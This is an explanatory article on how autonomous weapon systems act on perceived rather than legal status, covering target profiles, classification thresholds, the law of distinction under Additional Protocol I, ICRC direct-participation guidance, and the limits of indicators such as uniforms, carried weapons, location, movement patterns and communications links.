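# Permission to use force based on perceived status in autonomous targeting systems

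## What it means for a weapon to act on perceived status

Status-based permission is a rule that allows force only against a target classified as having a given property, such as being a combatant, being armed or being a piece of military equipment. Soldiers have long applied such rules by looking, waiting, asking and judging. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator, so the machine applies the rule. The law of war permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives (the rule of distinction), and whether a target qualifies depends on what the person or object really is or does. The machine has only sensor readings and stored data as proxies for those facts, so it acts on perceived status, which may not match the target's real status.

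Weapons of this sort are older than artificial intelligence. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply it to a "what". An artillery crew aims at a place where it believes the enemy to be, so the shell can work without a description of the enemy. A landmine relies on a description, however crude, called a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings or data conditions that triggers an autonomous weapon to attack. For a typical anti-personnel mine, the profile is a weight of more than 10 kilograms on the pressure plate. The mine is designed for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can also set it off.

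Newer weapons have sensors that measure more kinds of things. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals among the things these sensors measure. No sensor can register legal status, so designers rely instead on indicators, which are observable signs such as a uniform, a rifle or a radar signal.

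### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Governments have argued for more than a decade about which weapons count as autonomous. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) finds the same core idea in the definitions used by the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars.

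On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems adopted a characterization of these systems by consensus, in a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) that also sets out possible elements of an international instrument. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and technical components that work together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes and analyzes the wording.

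The word "capable" makes this very broad. Sari points out that a literal reading might include a sensor or a data-processing node merely because it could feed an autonomous attack. Lundgren and Wood object that a system built only to destroy equipment also qualifies, since debris from what it hits can kill people below. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the draft in August 2026, the ICRC called the paragraph workable and urged states not to narrow it.

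Two passages from earlier drafts of the CCW GGE on LAWS's rolling text help show where machine selection begins. Under the December version, *Rolling Text* (2025), a system still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. The drafters added a counterpart in March 2026 and reworded it by June. Under the June wording, which Sari (2026) discusses in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a system does not count as autonomous when the people behind the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. A person who orders a weapon to destroy a particular tank has chosen the target, but if the order is to destroy any tank of a given type in a valley, the weapon selects the individual tank and must also establish that the object in view is a tank of that type.

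Decision-support software recommends or ranks targets but applies no force itself, and a human formally decides on the attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the modest example of computer vision that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons both classify, and a wrong classification by either can lead to the wrong person's death. With decision support, a human at least has a formal opportunity to catch the mistake.

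### From legal category to permission to fire

Between the rule and the shot lie five steps.

1. Legal category: a person decides which class of people or objects the force may lawfully attack, for instance enemy combatants or hostile air-defence radars.
2. Indicator: a designer or commander picks an observable sign to represent that class.
3. Sensor reading: a camera, radar receiver or other instrument registers the sign, or fails to.
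4. Classification score: software compares the reading with the target profile and produces a number for how well they match.
5. Permission to fire: a rule turns the score into an attack if it is high enough and if any other conditions, such as place and time, also hold.

Any one of these can go wrong while the other four work perfectly. The legal category, for example, may be wrong. Article 36 cites a suggestion from the American debate over counting drone-strike casualties that "military-age" men could be assumed to be combatants. If a commander built that assumption into a weapon, flawless sensors and software would only make it more efficient at treating civilian men as combatants.

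Even when a target category is sound, the indicator used to identify it may be poor. Suppose a commander wants to hit enemy armoured vehicles, but the weapon targets the heat of any vehicle engine. On a road shared by military and civilian traffic, it will strike civilian vehicles without any malfunction.

The sensor reading can disappear even though the target's status has not changed. Sari, citing the manufacturer, reports that the Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact, although the silent radar is still a military radar. Software can also misread a clear image, and the reasons may be obscure. Article 36 warns that with machine learning, the features that produce a false match may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice.

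Rafael, the Israeli maker of the SPICE-250 guided munition, has treated the firing rule as a matter for the user's own policy and rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its forces may use force). This rule determines whether the weapon may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target. Given the same image and the same score, the weapon could therefore explode or not depending on how the user has set it.

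The ICRC's position paper similarly separates the sources of unreliability into the design of the profile, the accuracy of the sensor, the performance of the software and the accuracy of the strike. A figure for recognition accuracy is evidence about the sensor and the software, but not about whether what they recognise is a good indicator of status.

### A drone that looks for rifles

A commander might order an armed drone to attack people who carry rifles inside a marked area, believing that enemy fighters hold the area and that the civilians have left. The drone's indicator for the legal category of enemy combatants is then carrying a rifle inside that area.

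The drone's camera records a grid of brightness values, perhaps with a heat image, and its navigation system provides a location. The software detects a human figure and a long, thin shape near the hands, and scores the combination at, say, 0.9 for "person with rifle". The score is above the required level and the figure is inside the boundary, so the drone attacks. Article 36 writes that a weapon of this kind "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data".

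The number 0.9 describes only the picture, and much of what would establish the person's part in the war is outside it. The person might be an enemy soldier, but might also be a farmer guarding livestock, a police officer, a soldier from the drone's own side, or someone carrying home a gun found in a ditch. Even an enemy soldier may be trying to surrender. The legal justification for using force here rests mostly on the commander's belief that the civilians have left, which the drone cannot check. If a family came back an hour after launch, the drone would still be following an order based on that belief.

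A designer could add a list of signs that forbid an attack, such as raised hands or a medical emblem. Article 36 discusses a drawback of such proposals. People are supposed to count as civilians unless there is evidence otherwise, but a weapon that holds fire only for listed signs puts the burden on civilians to display one. The list would also have the same weaknesses as the profile it is meant to correct, since a wounded man lying on his rifle may show none of the listed signs.

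Article 36 concludes that combatant identity is too changeable for any set of markers to be reliable where civilians may be present. Its later *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* call for a categorical ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The argument about markers is hard to fault in the drone's case, because better cameras would show the rifle more clearly but would not settle whether the person is a combatant.

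### Two kinds of error and a threshold

A false positive is a protected person or object wrongly classified as a permitted target. A false negative is a permitted target that the system fails to classify as one, such as a fighter whose rifle is hidden under a coat. The threshold is the confidence score above which the system treats a classification as good enough to act on.

If the operators of the imagined drone set a high threshold, it will less often mistake a man with a spade for a man with a rifle, but it will also miss more riflemen who are half in shadow or partly behind a wall. Lowering the threshold will help it find more riflemen but also lead it to attack more men with spades. No threshold eliminates both errors, so the operators have to decide how to balance them before anyone comes into view.

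Raising the threshold does not protect the farmer, because he really is carrying a rifle and a clear image of him will score highly. He may be among the few people still above the new threshold. An engineer testing how well the software finds rifles would record him as a correct detection, but he is a civilian, so under the law he is a false positive. Anyone quoting an error rate therefore has to say whether it measures mistakes in detecting rifles or mistakes in identifying lawful targets.

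### Systems in use

The ICRC's position paper describes current practice as fairly conservative. Militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who is watching and can intervene. Mines are the major exception. Older defensive systems also have simple target profiles, so their operators are more likely to understand what might set them off, as PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) notes. The ICRC sees this restraint weakening as militaries add artificial intelligence and use autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

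The systems below differ mainly in how tightly the indicator is bound to the legal category.

Perceived status matches actual status most closely in missile defence. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980 and now adopted by more than twenty other states, searches for, tracks and fires on airborne threats with no operator input during the engagement. Israel's Iron Dome uses features such as direction and speed to determine whether something is a viable target, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026). Both systems classify objects, and few civilian objects behave like an incoming rocket.

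Weapons that home on radar emissions also classify an object. Some, like the American HARM missile, attack a radar that an operator has already chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, circles over an area until it finds a target, comparing any emission it detects with a stored library of hostile radars. Sari regards only the Harpy as truly selecting its target, while Lundgren and Wood say the usual definition covers older weapons, including anti-radiation missiles generally. Either way, the emission is a strong indicator because it is what distinguishes an active air-defence radar.

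The fit is looser with image recognition. The SPICE-250, a guided munition and not a loitering one, compares its camera images with learned features of a target type. It classifies objects, but Sari calls those features proxies, whose value depends on how closely they correspond to the legally relevant property. Among loitering munitions, the most cited case is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel said it had a "fire, forget and find" capability. People were evidently attacked, but that phrase does not establish whether the munition itself classified a person, a vehicle or neither. Sari doubts that it carried out the whole targeting process on board.

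Drones with automatic final guidance, such as those used in the war in Ukraine, may be less autonomous than they look. In the basic version, a pilot chooses a person or an object on the video feed, and software then steers the last stretch of the flight, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot classifies the target, and the software only has to track it. Under the ICRC's definition, "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A drone that searched for its own target in the final stretch would be a different case.

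Data-driven target recommendation relies least on any single physical sign. The Pentagon's Project Maven applies computer vision to drone video, satellite imagery and other sources to detect, classify and track objects for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telecommunications, imagery and location data, for example to confirm that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address. In that example, the system classifies both an object (the address) and the person who makes it of interest, whom it detects only through a telephone.

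## Who may be attacked under the law of war

A commander who uses any of these systems must first choose a lawful class of target. Most of the rules for that choice are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty on wars between states that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under Article 48, the rule of distinction, warring parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Article 51 bars attacks on civilians, as well as indiscriminate attacks, which include any not directed at a specific military objective.

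More than 170 states, including Russia and Ukraine, have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Turkey have not. States outside the treaty are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice counted distinction among the "intransgressible" principles of customary law. The Protocol's more detailed provisions are less firmly established, because states outside the treaty accept some of them as custom and reject others.

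An army can strike a lawful target without violating distinction even when it expects civilians nearby to die. But it must take feasible steps to reduce the harm, and the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A weapon can therefore classify its target correctly and still carry out an unlawful attack because of the danger to civilians nearby.

### Soldiers and permission by membership

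Under Article 43, a state's armed forces consist of all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that state. All their members except medical personnel and chaplains are combatants. Membership alone makes a combatant a lawful target. An enemy may lawfully kill a soldier who is asleep, unarmed, cooking or driving away from the front, without having to show that the soldier poses a threat. The main exception is a soldier who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through capture, surrender, wounds or sickness.

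In return, Article 44 obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack, which regular armies do by wearing uniforms. The article makes a concession to guerrillas. Where the fighting makes it impossible for an armed combatant to stand out from civilians, he keeps his status if he carries his weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him moving up to attack. President Reagan cited this concession in 1987 as one of his reasons for refusing to seek ratification of the Protocol.

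A combatant who fails to meet even the looser standard loses the right to prisoner-of-war status if captured, but he does not become a civilian. A uniform is therefore only evidence of membership in the armed forces. A soldier in civilian clothes remains a lawful target, although the enemy may be unable to tell that he is one.

Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion, as everyone outside a list of combatant categories. A person judging by appearances would misclassify some people under this definition. Villagers who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader, with no time to organise, count as combatants even without uniforms if they carry their weapons openly and respect the laws of war. Supply contractors and war correspondents who travel with an army are not on the list, so they remain civilians even when sitting in a military truck.

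### Civilians and permission by conduct

Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Permission to attack a civilian therefore depends on what that person is doing. Owning a rifle, supporting the enemy's cause or being a man of fighting age does not amount to direct participation.

The Protocol does not define direct participation, and for decades armies worked out their own definitions. The ICRC convened about fifty legal experts between 2003 and 2008 to clarify the phrase. In February 2009 it adopted the resulting *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, written by its legal adviser Nils Melzer (Melzer, 2009). The guidance sets out three tests, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation.

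1. Threshold of harm: the act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack. The harm need not actually follow.
2. Direct causation: the act must be expected to cause the harm in a single step, or must form an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
3. Link to the conflict: the purpose of the act must be to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

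Under the second test, a civilian who delivers ammunition by truck to a gun firing at the front participates directly in hostilities, but one who carries the same ammunition from a factory to a port does not, because too many steps lie between the delivery and any harm. An army may still destroy the second truck, since ammunition is a military objective, but the expected harm to the driver counts as civilian harm.

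For the third test, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them for his own profit, he remains protected from attack. If he is taking them to the other side, he loses protection while the theft lasts. The two thefts could look identical on video. Melzer ties the test to the objective purpose of the act, so an observer would not need to know the thief's private thoughts, but would still have to learn where the weapons are going.

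Military lawyers have criticized the causation test most strongly. Under Melzer's account, someone who plants a roadside bomb participates directly in hostilities, but someone who assembles one in a workshop does not. The lawyers object that soldiers facing these bombs would have to wait until the last and most dangerous stage before using lethal force against the people involved. The objection is serious, but the critics need a limit too. If making a weapon counts as direct participation, every worker in an arms factory becomes a target, which few of them want.

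The guidance is also only the ICRC's reading of the law, and governments are free to adopt another. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the approach of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which considers the whole situation and has no fixed set of tests that an act must pass. The American approach lets a legal adviser with good intelligence consider facts that Melzer's tests would exclude. It is harder to turn into a target profile, because nobody can list in advance the circumstances that will matter. Melzer's tests are easier to write down, but they depend on causes and purposes that a sensor does not measure.

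### Fighters without uniforms

The categories fit best when two uniformed armies fight each other. In a non-international armed conflict, such as a civil war, at least one side is an armed group rather than a state. Treaty law for these wars uses the terms "civilian", "armed forces" and "organised armed group" but largely leaves them undefined, and it does not give the group's fighters formal combatant status.

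Both extreme ways of filling that gap cause problems. If all rebels count as civilians who sometimes participate directly in hostilities, they regain protection whenever they put their weapons down, and the army may not attack a rebel unit resting between battles. The law of war would still allow attacks on the army's soldiers at any time. If everyone associated with the rebels counts as a member of an armed force, the army could kill the people who feed them.

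Melzer's solution is the continuous combat function. People whose lasting role in an armed group is to take a direct part in hostilities are members of its fighting force and cease to be civilians. Every Casualty Counts' *Combatant status* explains that an enemy may attack them, as it may attack soldiers in a national army, even when they are not fighting, for as long as they belong to the group. Recruiters, fundraisers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also have a combat role. According to National Security Law Brief, the ICRC reasoned that treating long-term fighters as civilians who had lost their protection for the whole war would undermine the categories on which the principle of distinction depends.

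Critics with military backgrounds often object that an army's cook is a combatant while a rebel group's cook is a civilian under the guidance. They think this gives an advantage to groups that avoid uniforms and keep no membership rolls. The difference has some basis, because an army trains and arms its cooks, can order them to fight, and has records that show who belongs. An armed group may have no such records, and a rule that covered everyone who supports it could expose much of a village to attack.

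Human rights lawyers have worried about the opposite error, because once intelligence officers conclude that a man has a continuous combat function, their army may kill him at home, while he is doing nothing hostile, based on an assessment he has never seen and cannot contest.

The US manual's category is broader than the one in Melzer's ICRC guidance because it covers anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group. A man who has sworn allegiance to the group but only cooks for it could be a lawful target under the US rule and a civilian under the ICRC's. Two allied armies using the same software in the same area might therefore need different target categories.

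Membership based on a continuous combat function is hard to see because it depends on what a person does over time. A man with this function can look like his neighbours for most of the day. An army can usually identify fighters only by collecting information over weeks from informants, intercepted calls and surveillance, and each of these sources can be wrong about a particular man.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot comply with the law. The essay separates wars with recognisable fighters, which it labels "international", from wars with unrecognisable fighters, which it labels "non-international". It argues that where armies wear uniforms and the aim is to destroy equipment, distinction is largely "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition". It concedes that the labels fit imperfectly. Some wars between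 states involve fighters without uniforms, and some civil wars are between forces that are easy to tell apart, so a commander cannot infer from a war's legal type whether uniforms will reliably identify fighters.

### What makes an object a military objective

Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

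A tank or a warship contributes to military action by its nature. A hill may do so by its location, and a hotel by its use if troops are sleeping there. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross contributes by its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Whether the hill, hotel or bridge qualifies as a target depends on facts outside the object itself. For example, the hotel will look much the same in a picture whether or not troops are sleeping there. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

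The second half of the test requires some judgment even when the target is a tank. Destroying a wrecked and abandoned tank may offer no definite advantage, although its shape still matches the profile.

States largely agree on the wording of the definition. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Military objectives* notes that treaties that apply in civil wars contain an identical definition, and that some states outside the Protocol accept it as custom. The United States accepts the definition but reads it more broadly than most of its allies do. It counts as military objectives some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities whose revenue pays for the fighting. Many other governments and the ICRC consider that connection too remote.

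### People and objects that look military

Several protected groups wear uniforms, carry weapons or travel in military vehicles. The protections in the table are conditional, and most can lapse if someone abuses them to harm the enemy.

| Who or what | Why it can look military | Source of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Army medics and chaplains | They wear uniform and move with their units, and medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients | Article 43(2) excludes them from the combatants |
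| Medical aircraft | They may belong to the armed forces, and may carry light arms for the crew's defence as well as weapons taken from the wounded | Articles 24 to 28 |
| Civil defence workers | They may organise along military lines and carry light weapons, and some are soldiers permanently assigned to the work | Articles 62 and 65 to 67 |
| Aircrew parachuting from an aircraft in distress | They are enemy combatants in military clothing | Article 42, which does not protect airborne troops |
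| Contractors and correspondents with an army | They travel in its convoys and may live on its bases | Article 50(1) leaves them in the civilian category |
| Guns that guard a dam or nuclear power station | They are working weapons | Article 56(5), if they serve only to defend the site and can only repel an attack |

The guns at the dam are a problem even for the ICRC's cautious approach. Guns are military by nature, and a profile built to find them would match these too. Their protection depends on what they are there to defend, so a commander in a state bound by the Protocol would have to exclude the site from the weapon's search area in advance.

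Police officers are normally civilians, but a state may incorporate an armed police force into its armed forces, which makes the officers lawful targets. Article 43(3) then requires the state to notify the other side. The officers may keep the same uniforms, pistols and vehicles, so their change in status may not be visible.

### The rule on doubt

Armies often have to act before they are sure who someone is. Article 50(1) requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) also requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that a house, school, place of worship or other object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. This presumption is narrower than the one for people because it does not cover objects with no normal civilian purpose.

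Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its presumption. If the slightest uncertainty counted, almost no attack could go ahead. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. The ICRC describes the task as assessing whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, and treats the presumption of civilian status as an additional safeguard under the Protocol.

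The United States once rejected the presumption of civilian status. According to the Lieber Institute commentary *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the Defense Department's 2015 Law of War Manual quoted the two articles and then asserted that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The manual argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than was realistic in war, and that it might encourage defenders to neglect their own duty to keep soldiers and civilians apart.

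The Department of Defense reversed its position on 31 July 2023. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the Department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets. The Department stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they had.

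A military lawyer who had advised commanders under the old text wrote in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series that the practitioners he had spoken to reacted unfavourably to the change "without exception". He argued that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that a lawyer now has to tell a commander to presume that someone is a civilian without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also found that the revision had created confusion about implementation, although the paper's title suggests a smaller practical effect than the lawyers feared.

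The lawyers have identified a real gap, but it already existed under the 2015 text, when a commander also needed some basis for believing that a target was lawful and the text gave no figure. Commanders can work with an unstated standard because they apply it case by case, but an autonomous weapon needs a threshold before launch. Whoever sets that threshold has to choose a number that neither the Protocol nor the manual supplies.

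Three versions of the rule on people are therefore in force. Most parties to the Protocol are bound by Article 50(1) as written, while Britain applies it with its declaration about substantial doubt. US military personnel follow the 2023 manual, which Krass described as authoritative guidance for the Department, though not necessarily the view of the US government as a whole. The Department can revise the manual again without negotiating with anyone. States that have neither joined the Protocol nor adopted such a policy are bound by custom, and the Pentagon's lawyers have changed their position on whether custom includes a presumption.

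### Human duties and the information available

Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I places these duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also warn civilians in advance of attacks that may affect them, where circumstances permit, and call off or halt an attack once it is clear that its target is not a military objective. Article 36 places an earlier duty on states. When a state develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

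A machine cannot hold any of these duties. The ICRC holds that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, although some supporters of autonomous weapons describe the weapons as making decisions. In its view, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Unlike a soldier with a rifle, who judges the person in his sights, the user has to make this judgment about people and objects he has not seen.

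Whether a user's decision is lawful depends on the information reasonably available at the time, not on whether the user turns out to be right. This standard goes back to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic at Nuremberg. In 1944 Rendulic ordered his troops to devastate the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him given what he knew, although it convicted him of other crimes.

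*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law therefore requires different things of different attackers. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look closely at the man in front of him, so he may have to recognise that an enemy is out of the fight. A helicopter crew firing at the same trench may have no way of knowing. The essay concludes that a method of attack is not illegal merely because it makes an enemy's status difficult to determine.

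That conclusion is sound for the helicopter but harder to apply to a weapon that acts alone. The helicopter crew can take a second look or call the troops on the ground. The user of an autonomous weapon limits the information available at the moment of the strike by choosing the weapon, its sensors and its search area before launch. Article 57 also covers that choice, because it requires attackers to verify their targets and to consider civilian harm when choosing their means of attack. A commander who could feasibly have used a method that provided more information cannot simply rely on not having had it.

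A civilian whom a commander reasonably mistakes for a fighter is still a civilian. The reasonableness of the mistake bears only on whether the attacker broke the law, and lawyers disagree about how far it excuses the attacker. The dispute became urgent after a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on a Saturday morning in 2026, killing or injuring most of the roughly 260 pupils there. Marta Bo writes in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that the question of whether targeting errors can violate the law, and even amount to war crimes, is central to the debate over targeting rules. Lawfare's analysis of the strike pointed out that the US manual treats a civilian school as a civilian object unless "the available information evaluated in good faith" indicates otherwise. Investigators applying that rule would have to establish what information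 the planners had about the building and what more they could feasibly have found out.

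## The visible signs and data used in place of legal status

Soldiers ordered to attack members of the enemy's armed forces can work out for themselves who qualifies, but software needs a description it can compute. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, points out that the law of targeting leaves much to the judgement of a "reasonable commander", and that armed forces using artificial intelligence have to convert such qualitative judgements into technical parameters. Each parameter is an indicator of status, and whoever chooses it makes an assumption about how people dress, travel and communicate in a particular war. If the assumption is wrong, the system produces false positives, false negatives or both.

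### Military equipment

Autonomous targeting systems use a weapon's shape, heat, engine noise or radio emissions as signs that it belongs to the legal category of objects that are military by nature. These signs work best at sea and in the air. Nathan Wood of the Hamburg University of Technology writes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that warships have no civilian counterparts that could reasonably cause confusion, and that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners. The point about speed holds for fighters but not for military transports and tankers, some of which are converted airliners.

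Land has more objects that a weapon can mistake for its target. Some anti-tank weapons find vehicles by sound or ground vibrations, and Wood acknowledges that they may pick out construction or farm machinery instead. Anti-radiation missiles may home in on a civilian radar station. He considers such mistakes fairly predictable. A commander who knows that bulldozers are working in a valley, for example, can keep the weapon out of it.

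Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and rush assault troops forward. A target profile limited to armoured vehicles would miss all of these, and one wide enough to include them would also match the cars of people living nearby. The advocacy group Article 36 supports limiting the types of target a weapon can engage, partly because a narrower type includes fewer unintended objects.

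### Uniforms

A uniform indicates membership in the armed forces. The law supports it more directly than any other visible sign of a person's status, because combatants have a duty to distinguish themselves from civilians. Wood argues that an autonomous weapon would only need to recognize an enemy uniform about as well as a human soldier could, and that machines can already do this.

Even a system that recognised military clothing perfectly would select medics, chaplains and wounded soldiers, as well as hunters and teenagers in army-surplus jackets. It would miss a soldier in a civilian coat. In practice, a system would also miss many soldiers in correct uniform, because camouflage makes them hard to see. Opposing armies may also wear similar patterns. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have wrapped coloured tape around their arms and helmets to avoid shooting their own comrades. A targeting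 profile based on this tape would depend on a marker that anyone can put on or take off in seconds.

### A carried weapon

Even a rifle, seemingly the plainest sign of a fighter, is used to indicate several legal categories. In a war between states, it suggests that its carrier is a combatant. In a civil war, it suggests that the carrier is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities or someone with a continuous combat function in an armed group.

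Many armed people are protected from attack. Where a state has collapsed, farmers, shopkeepers and drivers may carry rifles because nobody else will protect them. Wood accepts that in such places civilians and combatants may look the same and carry the same arms. Police officers and guards at banks, warehouses and aid depots carry weapons for their work. Medics may carry sidearms, and under the First Geneva Convention a medical unit keeps its protection even when it holds rifles taken from the wounded and not yet handed in. Drone footage of a medic carrying one of those rifles away from a casualty would show a person in army uniform with a rifle.

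Many lawful targets carry nothing that a camera could identify as a weapon. A drone pilot holds a controller, and an artillery observer may hold only a radio. Wood's list of civilian activities that can amount to direct participation includes serving as a lookout, calling in mortar strikes on a mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying improvised explosive devices. A system that selects targets by their weapons would attack a shopkeeper with a rifle and miss a lookout with a phone, even though the lookout may be more dangerous to a patrol.

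A targeting profile restricted to mortars, heavy machine guns and anti-tank launchers would match far fewer civilians than one covering any weapon, because few civilians own these, but it would also miss most ordinary infantry. Leaving out pistols would help medics and police officers who carry only sidearms, but not the many police officers and guards who carry rifles.

### Armed and aiming

Wood adds a second condition to deal with armed civilians. He reasons that in a war without uniforms, an attacker should treat people of uncertain status as civilians and hold fire until they take a direct part in hostilities. A machine could apply this rule by checking whether a person is armed and, if so, whether they are using the weapon in a way that permits an attack, such as by pointing it at friendly troops or legally protected people. He describes both checks as "amenable to object recognition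 tasks" and thinks attacks based on them are unlikely to hit protected people. He adds in a footnote that direct participation is much broader than these two checks, which he offers as a conservative approach for machines.

A rifle is a visible object, so software can judge whether someone is holding one, with a measurable rate of error. One of Wood's examples shows why that rate matters. He imagines a small armed drone sent into an enemy headquarters where five to ten civilians also work. The drone recognises combat dress with high reliability but weapons with only medium reliability. He expects it to kill three to five of the civilians because it mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The numbers are illustrative, and he uses them to argue that the drone is preferable to a bomb that would kill everyone in the building. But this drone fires at people who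 seem to be armed. His stricter rule for wars without uniforms would require it to wait until a person also appeared to aim the weapon at someone.

Aiming is harder to reduce to object recognition because it is a relation between a weapon and whatever is in front of it. Software can estimate the direction of a barrel from an image, but to establish that the barrel points at friendly troops or protected people, it must also locate those people and determine their status. A police officer aiming at an armed robber and a fighter aiming at a civilian may look much the same in an image.

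The image also does not show why a person is using violence. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is linked to the conflict, and civilians who use force to defend themselves against looting, rape or murder by soldiers do not meet that test. A villager who aims at soldiers robbing his house therefore remains protected, although he satisfies both of Wood's conditions.

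Part of the claim holds despite these objections. A weapon that attacked only people aiming at friendly troops whose positions it knew would make far fewer mistakes than one that attacked everybody with a rifle. Wood is also right that human soldiers facing fighters without uniforms often have to wait for a hostile act. But the weapon would leave many fighters unattacked, since even in the middle of a battle a fighter spends little time aiming. A commander who wanted to clear fighters from a district would find the rule frustrating and might be tempted to drop the second condition.

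### Presence in an area

A person's location does not make them a combatant, although an object's location can make it a military objective. Commanders may still treat presence in an area as a sign of membership in the enemy force when they believe that no civilians remain there, for instance after ordering civilians to leave.

Treating everyone in a closed area as a fighter wrongly includes civilians who could not leave (such as the sick and their carers), refused to go, or came back for food or belongings. It also misses every fighter outside the boundary. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (2025) cites an investigation by Haaretz into killings in the Netzarim Corridor, a strip that the Israeli army held across Gaza. The army had said that one division killed 200 "terrorists" there, but Haaretz could verify only 10 of them as Hamas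 operatives. Some of the others may also have been fighters, and the figures do not show why soldiers opened fire, but they suggest that an army's label for people killed in a closed area is poor evidence of who those people were.

### Patterns of movement and signature strikes

Men who gather at night, travel in convoy or load a lorry near a front line may be preparing an attack. An observer who relies on such patterns treats behaviour over hours or days as a sign of direct participation in hostilities or a continuous combat function.

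The United States attacked people on this basis well before the current generation of targeting software. In "signature strikes", which it carried out in Pakistan from about 2008 and later in Yemen, operators attacked people for behaviour that matched what analysts associated with militants, without knowing their names. A "personality strike" was aimed at an individual whom analysts had identified. Signature strikes were not attacks by autonomous weapons, because humans interpreted the surveillance and decided to fire, but those humans used a behavioural profile to judge whether a person had a status that permitted attack.

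Such a profile can match a wedding party, a tribal council or a group of smugglers, particularly in regions where many men carry rifles, and it can miss a fighter who travels alone and keeps regular hours. Longer surveillance does not always help, because tracking movement does not reveal captives who are kept indoors. In April 2015 President Obama disclosed that a US strike on an al-Qaeda compound that January had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. He said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no reason to think they were there.

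### Links in communications data

Phone records, messages and contact lists may contain evidence of a continuous combat function that no video image would show.

A link shows that two people were in contact, but not why. A fighter's phone connects him to his commander, but also to his mother, his doctor and his mechanic. Link analysis can therefore implicate relatives, colleagues and whoever now owns a fighter's old handset. It is likely to miss fighters who send messages by courier or leave their phones at home, and the most careful commanders have good reason to do both.

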